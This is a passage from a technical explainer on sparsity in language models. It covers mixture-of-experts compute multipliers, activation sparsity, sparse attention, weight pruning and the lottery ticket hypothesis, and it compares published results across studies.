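The second figure is 33 times the first. Only the first estimates the computation DeepSeek's chips performed, and it leaves out attention between tokens and all training after the main run. For V4-Flash, trained on 32 trillion tokens, the corresponding figures are 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

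The total-parameter figure is probably higher than what a dense model of the same ability would need. The two would be equal only if V4-Pro's compute multiplier were 33, and experiments have found much smaller multipliers.

### Measuring the saving at equal compute

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained MoE language models at Apple with five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget they varied the total number of parameters and the sparsity, and trained each model on as many tokens as the budget allowed. They define sparsity by experts:

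S = (E − K) ÷ E

where E is the number of experts in a layer and K is the number chosen. S is 0 for a dense model, 87.5% if the router chooses one expert in 8, and about 97% if it chooses one in 32. The experiments covered seven levels from 0 to 98%.

At every compute budget, the loss fell as sparsity rose, as long as the total number of parameters could grow. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so each token took less compute and they could be trained on more tokens within the same budget.

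Abnar and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss. With the fitted values rounded, and with N for total parameters and D for training tokens, it is

loss = 16,600 ÷ N^0.60 + 5,460 ÷ D^0.40 + 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.17 + 17.3 ÷ [(1 − S)^0.16 × N^0.16] + 0.94

The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, as in scaling laws for dense models. The third shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The fourth grows as the model becomes sparser, because (1 − S) × N is roughly the number of active parameters, and having fewer of them raises the loss. The last term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became.

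According to the formula, the best dense model that 10²¹ FLOP can train has about 2.5 billion parameters and is trained on 68 billion tokens. An MoE that uses one expert in 8 would reach the same loss with about 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a compute multiplier of 3.5. With one expert in 32, it would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a multiplier of 6.6. These calculations assume that a single expert runs for each token and that attention has a third as many parameters as one expert, as in Abnar and colleagues' own estimate of FLOP.

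An informal reading of the paper's graphs puts the multipliers at about 3 and 6, which agrees fairly well. The multipliers depend on which model sets the target. If the target is instead the loss that the sparse models reach with 10²¹ FLOP, a dense model would need 4.0 times as much compute to match a model that uses one expert in 8, and 9.3 times as much to match one that uses one in 32. But dense models that large are far outside the range that Abnar and colleagues tested. The formula is also less accurate for very sparse models. It explains 99% of the variation in the results used to fit it, but only 68% in the models with 98% sparsity, which Abnar and colleagues held back as a test.

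### The Ling team's efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues call the multiplier "efficiency leverage" and fitted a law to it directly. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, and chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each compute budget. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they kept the compute per token fixed and varied only the total number of experts. The share of experts used for each token ranged from 100% to 0.8%, and 0.8% gave the lowest loss at every budget.

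For a budget of 10²² FLOP and experts of the best size, their law simplifies to

compute multiplier ≈ (A + 0.016)^(−0.63)

where A is the share of experts that run, including any shared expert. The multiplier is about 3.4 for one expert in 8 and 6.9 for one in 32. The small constant limits what further sparsity can achieve. Even if A fell almost to zero, the multiplier at this budget would not exceed about 13.

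Expert size also matters. Splitting each expert into smaller ones and running more of them lowered the loss at first, then raised it. Loss was lowest when each expert's internal width was about a sixth of the token vector's. A 2024 study led by Jan Ludziejewski found that smaller experts were always better and reported multipliers above 10. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study using a sparser base model and the same training settings at every scale.

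They then tested the law on a larger model. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and the dense model they compared it with has 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. According to Tian and colleagues' formulas, the sparse model was trained on roughly four times the optimal number of tokens for its compute budget and the dense model on about three times its optimal number, so the amount of data didn't give either a large advantage.

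The two sets of experiments agree well when the compute budgets are similar:

| Estimate of the compute multiplier | One expert in 8 | One expert in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues, matching a dense model trained with 10²¹ FLOP | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Abnar and colleagues, matching a sparse model trained with 10²¹ FLOP | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Tian and colleagues, 10²¹ FLOP | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Tian and colleagues, 10²² FLOP | 3.4 | 6.9 |

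In Tian and colleagues' law, ten times as much compute raises the multiplier by 16% with one expert in 8 active and by 26% with one in 32. Extending the law to 10²⁴ FLOP gives multipliers of 4.6 and 11, but they fitted it to budgets of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 3,000 times smaller. The multiplier may also not keep growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent. If only the constant changes, the multiplier is the same at every budget.

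A newer fit supports the basic finding that sparser models do better at equal compute. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained models with up to 79 billion total parameters and defined sparsity as the share of parameters that a token doesn't use. The loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, and they found a best level of sparsity only when they included the limits of real computer clusters.

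If the multiplier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 7, an equally good dense model would need about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate based on total parameters. Even with a multiplier of 13, it would need only 40% of that estimate. Counting total parameters therefore overstates both the compute DeepSeek used and the compute an equally good dense model would need.

### Why studies disagree

In an earlier, less favourable study from 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of MoEs over dense models shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. But they trained every model on the same amount of data. Tian and colleagues argue that this put the MoEs at a disadvantage, because MoEs make the best use of a compute budget with fewer active parameters and more tokens than dense models. Ling-mini-beta's loss fits this explanation, since it fell more slowly than the dense model's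 at first and caught up later.

Training both models on the same amount of data doesn't always put the sparse one at a disadvantage. Ling-mini-beta and the dense model it was compared with were also trained on the same tokens, but a trillion was plenty for both. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, likewise matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model with about 2.5 times as many active parameters. An equal-data comparison mostly shows whether the sparse model had enough data to match the dense one.

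MoE models save much less compute when they must take up the same amount of memory as dense models. Li and colleagues compared MoE and dense models with the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. Among models with about 2 billion parameters, the MoE had the lower loss if it used between roughly 15% and 48% of its parameters for each token, and it did best at about 20%. At that level, its loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's, but 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times as much compute. Interpolating between the two dense models suggests that a dense model would need about 1.4 times as much training compute to match the MoE.

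Li and colleagues found the same best share, 20%, in models with 7 billion parameters. They say this contradicts Abnar and colleagues, who found that the best sparsity depends on model size, and suggest that many of the models in that study were undertrained. But Abnar and colleagues also found that a model with a fixed total number of parameters can be too sparse, because making it sparser leaves fewer parameters active. If we treat the share of active experts as the share of active parameters, their formula puts the best share at 21% for Li and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter ones. The two studies then nearly agree on the smaller models and differ by less than a factor of two on the larger ones.

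So a multiplier of 7 and one of 1.4 can both be right. The 7 applies to a developer who is short of compute but has memory to spare, and the 1.4 to one who has to fit the model into a fixed amount of memory. A forecast of training compute should normally use the kind of multiplier that assumes spare memory, if developers can keep adding memory.

### The cost in data and stored parameters

It is well established that sparse models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The informal reading of Abnar and colleagues' graphs suggests that it grows in proportion to the compute saving, to three times as many tokens per active parameter for one expert in 8 and six times as many for one in 32. Their fitted formula gives much smaller figures, about 1.5 and 1.8 times as many at 10²¹ FLOP. Tian and colleagues' fits fall in between,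 with 2.8 times as many for an MoE that uses about one expert in 13. The claim that data needs rise in proportion to the multiplier has little support.

Total training data increases by less than these ratios. At a fixed budget, a model trained on more tokens must use less compute for each, so a ratio of 2.8 means about 1.7 times as many tokens and 40% less compute per token. At 10²¹ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' fits give 104 billion tokens for the MoE and 63 billion for the dense model.

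An MoE needs much more data when the total number of parameters is held fixed. Li and colleagues' best MoE with 2 billion parameters needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model to use the same compute. They therefore also trained MoEs on repeated text. With 7 billion parameters, an MoE trained this way still beat a dense model trained once on the same text. Two passes did little harm, but more than two made the results consistently worse, so repetition can supply only part of the extra data.

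Developers of current models use far more data than these optimal ratios require. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, V4-Flash on about 2,500, and A.X K2 on only 260 (about 8.5 trillion tokens in total). The best dense model in Abnar and colleagues' formula uses about 28. Developers have a reason to train a small model for longer whether or not it is sparse, because a small model costs less to run.

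Sparser models need to store more parameters. By Abnar and colleagues' formula, the best model for 10²¹ FLOP has 2.5 billion parameters if it is dense, about 12 billion if it uses one expert in 8, and about 45 billion if it uses one in 32. Going from one in 8 to one in 32 multiplies the parameters by about 3.6 and, on the estimates in the table, roughly doubles the saving in compute.

### Reasoning and the recall of facts

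All these multipliers are based on the models' loss, which is averaged over every kind of text. Models with the same loss can still be good at different things, and several studies suggest that sparsity helps more with storing facts than with reasoning.

Abnar and colleagues tested this by comparing models with the same loss but different sparsity. The sparser models did as well as the denser ones on tests of world knowledge and language understanding, but somewhat worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models used too little compute per token for this kind of task. At equal training compute, though, the sparse model has the lower loss, so it may still do better than the dense one on reading comprehension.

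In a 2024 study by Samy Jelassi and colleagues, adding experts kept improving a model's ability to memorise. On complex reasoning, the gains levelled off and the MoEs fell behind dense models with the same total number of parameters. This comparison, which holds memory equal, is the least favourable one for sparse models.

Ling-mini-beta's results are more mixed and don't divide cleanly into strong recall and weak reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, by far its largest shortfall. But it scored higher than the dense model on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.8 to 23.7), and on a test of multi-step logic (61.3 to 55.6). On MMLU, which mostly tests academic knowledge, it led by only 53.1 to 51.1.

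Li and colleagues' models with 7 billion parameters show some of the expected pattern. After fine-tuning, a short second stage of training on example answers, the models that used less than 20% of their parameters overtook the dense model on knowledge but remained well behind in mathematics. The dense model had used about twice as much training compute. Repeating the training text hurt knowledge most. In the MoE that used 20% of its parameters, repetition lowered the MMLU score from 32.9 to 24.6. That model's average on three reasoning tests rose, but only because one score jumped from 36 to 49 while the other two fell.

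A model can make up for low compute per token by producing more tokens. Abnar and colleagues tested several models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family on school mathematics problems, varying the length of their written reasoning. The one MoE among them gained more accuracy from each extra word than they would expect of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports something similar at a much larger scale. V4-Flash is weaker than V4-Pro on knowledge, which the report attributes to its smaller size, but achieves comparable results on reasoning when allowed to think for longer. Flash has fewer total and fewer active parameters than Pro, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Longer thinking also increases inference compute. With 13 billion active parameters against Pro's 49 billion, Flash can produce almost four times as many tokens before it uses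 more compute than Pro, ignoring the compute used for attention.

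## Inactive units inside ordinary layers and sparse attention

A network can have many inactive units even without a router, because ReLU sets every negative sum to zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Zonglin Li and colleagues showed that transformers with ReLU layers become sparse during ordinary training, across a range of designs, depths and kinds of data.

*BitSparse* (2026) shows this happening in a small language model with 162 million parameters. About half of its activations are zero at the start of training, as expected when random weights make positive and negative sums equally likely, and the share quickly rises to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, the share is 92.7%. Both models use squared ReLU, which squares the positive outputs of ordinary ReLU and leaves its zeros unchanged.

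Most recent language models use smoother functions because they predict text slightly better. A common one is SiLU:

SiLU(x) = x ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A sum of −5 gives −0.03 and a sum of −1 gives −0.27, so negative sums produce small values instead of zeros. To skip any work, a program has to treat values below some threshold as zero, which changes the layer's output, whereas skipping the zeros that ReLU produces does not.

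### Skipping work in a gated layer

The feed-forward layers of current models usually have three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. For an input vector x, the layer computes

output = W_down × [A(W_gate × x) ⊙ (W_up × x)]

where A is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If a unit's gate value is zero, its product is zero whatever the up matrix contributes. The program can then skip that unit's row of the up matrix and its column of the down matrix. It still needs the whole gate matrix to find out which units are zero.

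This limits the saving. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, calculate that if a share s of the gate values is zero, the layer's operations fall by a factor of

3 ÷ (3 − 2s)

With 90% zeros the factor is 2.5, and it cannot exceed 3. A larger factor requires a gate that takes less compute or a way to guess which units will be zero.

### A model with 29 active units out of 5,632

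In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) made only two changes to the usual training recipe. They used ReLU for the gate and added a loss penalty proportional to the average size of the feed-forward activations. The sparse coding model of the visual cortex uses the same kind of penalty.

Their main test model has 1.5 billion parameters and feed-forward layers 5,632 units wide. Trained without the penalty, it used an average of 911 units per layer for each token, or 16%. With the penalty they recommend, it used 29, or 0.5%. That happens to be close to the 0.4% of cortical neurons that the brain has enough energy to fire at 50 spikes per second at the same time, but Cetin and colleagues could have chosen almost any percentage by changing the penalty. The strongest penalty they tried left an average of less than one active unit per layer.

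The model with 29 active units averaged 46.2% on seven multiple-choice tests, against 46.4% without the penalty. These tests aren't very sensitive, though. On CommonsenseQA, for example, every model scored about 20%, the rate for guessing among five answers. The difference is clearer in the loss, which rose from 2.255 to 2.297 with the penalty. A SiLU model trained on the same amount of text did better than both, with a loss of 2.240 and an average score of 47.1%. Making the penalty 50% stronger lowered the average score to 44.8%.

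The number of active units varies widely from token to token. Within a layer, the token that activates the most units often activates more than ten times as many as the average token. Fragments of web addresses, such as "nih" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", activate the fewest units, and the token that follows them is easy to predict. Words that reveal a lot about the subject of a passage, such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde", activate the most. The first few tokens of a text also activate many more units than later ones, perhaps because the model has no earlier context to rely on. An ordinary MoE model, by contrast, runs the same number of experts for every token.

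More than 30% of the units in the recommended model were dead, meaning that they stayed at zero for an entire training step of about a million tokens. A developer could delete any that never became active again, so this part of the sparsity is more like having a smaller network than choosing different units for different tokens. Cetin and colleagues largely prevented dead units by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after each step. The number of active units stayed at 29 and the average score rose slightly, to 46.6%, but the loss did not improve.

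The team wrote special programs for Nvidia's H100 chips so that the zeros would make the models run faster. The table compares models trained with and without the penalty. The speeds are for processing text in large batches.

| Parameters | Average score, without and with penalty | Change in forward-pass speed | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4%, 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
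| 1 billion | 44.6%, 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4%, 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1%, 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Larger models gained more, partly because they were sparser, with the average number of active units falling from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. But the speed-ups were much smaller than they would have been if running time had fallen in proportion to the number of operations. Given the layer sizes of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, skipping nearly all of the up and down matrices removes about 40% of its multiplications. A proportional drop in running time would have made the model about 67% faster, but it ran only 19% faster.

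### Predicting which units will be active

A program can avoid much of the work in the gate matrix by estimating its result first. *Deja Vu* (2023), by Zichang Liu and colleagues, is an early example for language models. It uses small trained networks to predict which units and which parts of attention matter for each input.

*SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) builds the predictor directly from the gate weights. Its test models include a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had retrained to use ReLU. That model's gate matrix has 11,008 rows, one for each unit, and 4,096 columns. *SVDP* approximates it by the product of two thin matrices, one 11,008 by 256 and the other 256 by 4,096. Multiplying a token's vector by the thin matrices gives a rough estimate of every unit's sum and takes 3.9 million multiplications, compared with 45 million for the full matrix.

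The program predicts that a unit will be active if its estimate for that unit is above the unit's own threshold. Serbin and colleagues set the thresholds using a few thousand tokens of sample text. They start with low thresholds that miss few active units, then repeatedly raise the one whose increase adds the least error to the layer's output, until the program rules out the desired share of units.

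For each new token, the program computes exact gate values only for the units that the predictor has not ruled out. It then drops any that turn out to be zero after all, and uses the up and down weights only for the rest. A unit wrongly predicted to be active therefore wastes one row of the gate matrix, while a unit wrongly predicted to be silent changes the model's output. In their example, the predictor rules out 50% of the units and the exact check raises this to 90%:

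| Step | Multiplications, dense | Multiplications, with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0 | 3.9 million |
| Gate matrix | 45.1 million | 22.5 million |
| Up and down matrices | 90.2 million | 9.0 million |
| Total | 135.3 million | 35.4 million |

The layer needs 3.8 times fewer multiplications, and the whole model generates text 1.64 times as fast. Its average benchmark score falls from 38.9% to 38.8%. Two other models that already used ReLU run up to 1.84 and 1.86 times as fast, and their scores fall by 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points.

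Serbin and colleagues also trained Deja Vu's predictors for the LLaMA model, following the published instructions. The speed-up was again 1.64, but the average score dropped to 33.4%. Most of the drop came from programming, where scores fell from 17.7% to 2.4% on one test and from 22.6% to 1.5% on another. The same predictors did almost no harm on multiple-choice science questions. Tests with short answers can therefore miss errors that build up when a model has to write a long one.

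These speed-ups are for one user's text, generated one token at a time. When a chip processes several tokens together, each has different zeros. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vortex* that efficient execution then usually requires skipping only the positions that are zero for every token in the batch. If each token has 90% zeros in independent positions, only 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of positions are zero for all 16 tokens in a batch. That share is almost nothing with 50% zeros per token, and 92% with 99.5%. Real tokens' zeros overlap more than this, but this effect is why extreme sparsity is much more useful than moderate sparsity in a busy data centre. Cetin and colleagues avoid the restriction by storing a separate list of active units for each token.

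### Thresholds for finished dense models

Developers can also make a trained SiLU model sparse by setting its smallest activations to zero. *ActTail* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this to the inputs of every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers, keeping only the K inputs with the largest absolute values for each matrix. Each discarded input would have multiplied one column of the matrix, so the program can skip that column.

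The method discards more inputs at some matrices than at others. Hou and colleagues set the number for each trained matrix using its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly its weights are correlated. Attention matrices generally keep more of their inputs than feed-forward matrices.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, use a threshold instead of a fixed K and try to repair some of the damage. Removing small activations shifts a layer's output, and part of the shift is similar for every input. To offset that part, they train a fixed set of extra activations, which they compare to the spontaneous firing of neurons in the brain. The effect of these activations can be stored as a constant and added to the output without extra matrix multiplications.

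Both teams report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The columns give the share of inputs set to zero.

| Model and method | Dense | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Hou and colleagues | 5.11 | – | 5.86 | 8.09 | 28.43 |
| Mistral-7B, Hou and colleagues | 4.91 | – | 5.57 | 7.70 | 21.63 |
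| Mistral-7B, Xu and colleagues | 5.49 | 5.86 | 6.51 | – | – |
| Llama3-8B, Xu and colleagues | 6.75 | 7.83 | 9.63 | – | – |

Quality declines slowly at first and then falls sharply. At 70% zeros, LLaMA2-7B's MMLU score drops from 45.8% to 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. ActTail's largest reported gain is a 40% reduction in perplexity at 80% zeros, compared with discarding the same share of inputs everywhere. That lowers LLaMA2-13B's perplexity from 29.7 to 17.8, still far above the dense model's 4.6. Hou and colleagues did not measure speed.

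The table doesn't show which method is better, because the tests differ. Both teams also ran versions of an older method called TEAL on Mistral-7B. At 60% zeros, the model's perplexity rose by 13% in Hou and colleagues' tests and by 26% in Xu and colleagues'. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues also sparsified the first tokens of each text, which are especially sensitive.

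Further training allows many more zeros than thresholds alone. Lomeli and colleagues cite a study in which an 8-billion-parameter model tolerated at most 40% zeros before its quality fell by 1%. Their own method replaces SiLU partway through training with a function that matches it for positive sums and is zero for negative ones. Training then continues with a penalty whose strength adjusts automatically until the model reaches a chosen sparsity. To reduce computation, they also replace the gate matrix with one built mostly from two thin matrices. Serbin and colleagues' predictor uses thin matrices too, but here they are part of the model, and training adapts to them. With 90% zeros, the feed-forward layers need 5.8 times fewer operations than the dense model's, and the loss is 0.93% higher. On a GPU, the feed-forward layers of a model with 5.8 billion parameters ran 3.3 times as fast.

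### Why attention can ignore most earlier tokens

In attention, the model stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. When it processes a new token, it computes a query vector and compares it with each key to get a score. The weight given to earlier token i is

weightᵢ = e^(scoreᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(scoreⱼ)

and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. The exponential greatly magnifies differences between scores. Suppose that 10 of 32,000 earlier tokens score 12 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Those 10 receive 98% of the total weight, so leaving out the other 31,990 changes little. With a lead of only 6 points, they would receive 11%, and the many small weights together would matter more than the few large ones.

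In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested how many earlier tokens 20 language models from five families can ignore. None had been trained to do so. In most tests, the program computed an attention score for every earlier token and then kept only the tokens with the highest scores. This measures how much quality the model loses when it uses few tokens, but it saves little work because the program still examines every token. At "50-fold sparsity", the model attends to one earlier token in 50. The models ignored tokens only while writing and read their prompts with full attention.

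On a hard set of retrieval tasks with 32,000 tokens of context, results depended strongly on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 60 to 38 at 50-fold sparsity, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of its dense score. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, which combine full attention with layers that need less compute, lost almost nothing at any size. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, tolerated 100-fold sparsity on these tasks and on competition mathematics, where its answers averaged about 25,000 tokens.

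Small models often failed because their attention was spread over many tokens, as in the example with a 6-point lead. Adding a random sample of the remaining tokens brought them close to their scores with dense attention, still at 50-fold sparsity. The models needed about the same share of tokens in texts of 128,000 tokens as in texts of 32,000, although one might expect a question to depend on a roughly fixed number of tokens.

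Joshi and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B on 114 programming tasks in which it worked as an agent for up to 250 turns. It solved 61.4% of them with full attention, 53.1% at 5-fold sparsity and 51.8% at a setting they call 50-fold, which kept 3.8% of tokens. On the 58 tasks where all three versions submitted a patch that could be tested, the rates were 77.6%, 79.3% and 75.9%, in the same order. They conclude that sparse attention matches full attention when the agent finishes its work.

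That comparison leaves out tasks on which the model ran out of turns, a type of failure that sparsity may cause. Software crashes account for some of the gap on the full set, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that rerunning the crashed tasks would give rates of 66.7%, 61.1% and 59.1%. They attribute the remaining gap to unstable server software, but their estimate already assumes that the crashed tasks are rerun. A likelier cause is that each sparse version ran out of turns on 11 tasks, compared with 4 for full attention. Seven extra failures in 114 tasks amount to about 6 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap. Sparse attention may therefore hurt performance over a long series of actions even when it doesn't lower scores on a retrieval test.

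The speed-up depends on how the program finds the important tokens. The table gives the speed-ups Joshi and colleagues measured on an H100 chip with 128,000 tokens of context, relative to a widely used program for full attention. The ranges run from processing one text at a time to processing 16 together.

| Sparsity | Attention to tokens already chosen | Including one method of choosing them |
|---|---|---|
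| 10-fold | 1.5–2.2 times as fast | 0.8–1.3 times |
| 50-fold | 5.6–10.5 times | 1.5–2.5 times |
| 100-fold | 10.3–20.1 times | 1.7–2.8 times |

The selection method in the last column computes a quick, approximate score for every earlier token, so its work still grows with the length of the text. Joshi and colleagues expect selection methods that need less computation to do better. These figures cover attention alone, and the rest of the model takes as long as before.

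### Savings in training

Most of these methods reduce only the compute for inference. When a developer applies a threshold to a finished dense model, training has already used about six FLOP per parameter for every token. Discarding half the inputs lowers inference from about two FLOP per parameter per token to one. If the model processes as many tokens in use as it did in training, its lifetime total falls from eight FLOP to seven, or by 12.5%. Xu and colleagues' correction adds a little training. Lomeli and colleagues' method can add a lot, because in their standard setup the model trains on more text after the activation function changes than before.

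Sparsity could save a larger share of computation in training than in inference if the model becomes sparse early. A unit with a gate value of zero also passes back no gradient, so the backward pass can skip its weights in all three matrices, including the gate. A dense layer performs 18 FLOP per unit and input dimension for each token, six for each matrix. An inactive unit needs only the two for the gate's forward pass. Skipping the rest would remove about half of all training operations for Cetin and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its sparsity settled after about a billion of the 30 billion training tokens, so it was sparse for nearly the whole run.

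In practice, that model trained only 11.6% faster, and it ended with a higher loss. Abnar and colleagues' formula, which they fitted to different text, gives a rough estimate that a dense model of this size could reach the sparse model's loss of 2.297 with about a quarter less training compute. The sparse model's higher speed saved only about 10% of the time, so training for sparsity probably took longer than dense training to reach the same loss. The model with 2 billion parameters gained more speed, partly because sparse activations take up less memory, which left room for larger batches.

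Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, recover the quality lost in sparse training by finishing with ordinary dense training. During the sparse steps, they set some weights and activations to zero in regular patterns that Nvidia's chips can skip. They estimate that a sparse step runs 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, based on timings of individual matrix multiplications. A 1-billion-parameter model trained for 30,000 sparse steps and then 30,000 dense steps reached a loss of 2.755, compared with 2.758 for fully dense training. By that estimate, the whole run is about 1.4 times as fast as dense training at equal quality.

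Their larger model, with 7 billion parameters, needed 38,000 dense steps after 10,000 sparse ones to match the dense model's loss. Madhyastha and colleagues list a speed-up of 1.39, but if the dense model also trained for 48,000 steps, these numbers give only 1.13. The speed-up would be only 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time. Both figures are far below the multipliers of 3 to 7 that researchers have measured for MoE models.

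Sparse attention can also reduce training compute if the model uses it during training. Joshi and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 added it in the later stages of training. The saving depends on the length of the training texts. In a model with a width of 8,000, comparing tokens with each other takes about a tenth of the computation for texts of 8,000 tokens, so sparse attention could save no more than that. For texts of 128,000 tokens, the share is about two-thirds. Attending to one token in 50 would remove most of it, though choosing the tokens would take some computation.

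## Removing connections: pruned networks and sparse wiring

Unlike silent units and unselected experts, pruned weights are gone for every token, so pruning can save memory as well as computation.

The simplest method is magnitude pruning. A developer trains a network, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and trains the rest further to compensate. Removing many weights at once does more damage, so most developers prune in small steps. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a version that prunes gradually during training and lets later updates restore removed weights. In over 4,000 experiments on a translation model and an image classifier, two much more complex methods did not consistently beat it.

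### Pruning a finished language model in one pass

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so developers often prune one in a single pass without further training. Magnitude pruning works badly here because it ignores the inputs. Suppose a unit computes 2a + 3b, and a and b are always equal. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 2, and leaves 3b, which is 40% too low. A method that accounts for how the inputs vary together can delete the 2 and raise the 3 to 5, which leaves the output unchanged.

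*SparseGPT* (2023), by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, does this for whole layers. It runs sample text through the model and collects each layer's inputs in a matrix X. It then scores the weight w on input j by the error that deleting it would cause once the other weights have adjusted:

score = w² ÷ [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The program deletes the weights with the lowest scores and adjusts the others. It removed 50–60% of the weights of two models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, with little loss of accuracy.

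Wanda, the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), is simpler. It scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, so it ranks above a weight of 1 on an input of size 2, which scores 2.

*The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents Whisper, a successor to SparseGPT designed to protect neurons that respond very differently to similar inputs. In two of the three feed-forward matrices, Whisper computes its pruning scores mainly from differences between pairs of inputs instead of from the inputs themselves. The table gives the share of weights removed and the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

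| Model | Dense | Magnitude, 50% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Whisper, 50% | Whisper, 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.31 | 6.09 | 6.04 | 9.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 | 4.99 | 3.91 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 150.9 | 8.76 | 7.80 | 7.64 | 13.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 | 17.91 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 6.88 |

At 50% sparsity, the choice of model matters more than which of the three newer methods is used. Whisper raises perplexity by 21% in Llama 2 70B and by 87% in Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on several times as much text, so they probably have fewer weights that can be removed without much harm. The early successes with one-pass pruning may therefore overstate how much developers can remove from current models.

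A heavily pruned model can also perform worse than a smaller dense one. With 65% of its weights removed, Llama 3.1 70B has about 25 billion left but averages 56.0% on six benchmarks, while the dense 8-billion-parameter model averages 61.5%. Further training would recover some of the loss, but Kong and colleagues left it out to compare the pruning methods alone.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

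If a network works with a tenth of its weights, training only that tenth could avoid most of the training compute, but it usually gives a less accurate network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting values are the problem. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can be trained alone from the same starting values to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

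To find a ticket, Frankle and Carbin saved the starting weights, trained the network, and removed the smallest 20% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their saved values and repeated the process. In a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights performed as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but drew new random starting values, the pruned network learned more slowly and lost accuracy after less pruning.

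The result did not carry over directly to larger networks. When Gale and colleagues trained the pruned structures of their translation model and image classifier from scratch, neither matched the accuracy of models pruned during training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that tickets for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 73.7% accuracy. That was 2.4 percentage points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% reached with randomly chosen connections.

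Resetting the weights to a slightly later point in training solves much of this problem. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that 70% of ResNet-50's weights can be removed without reducing accuracy if the remaining weights are reset to their values from 4.4% of the way through training. Frankle and colleagues suggest why this works. They trained copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when reset to a point after which the copies reached connected solutions regardless of data order.

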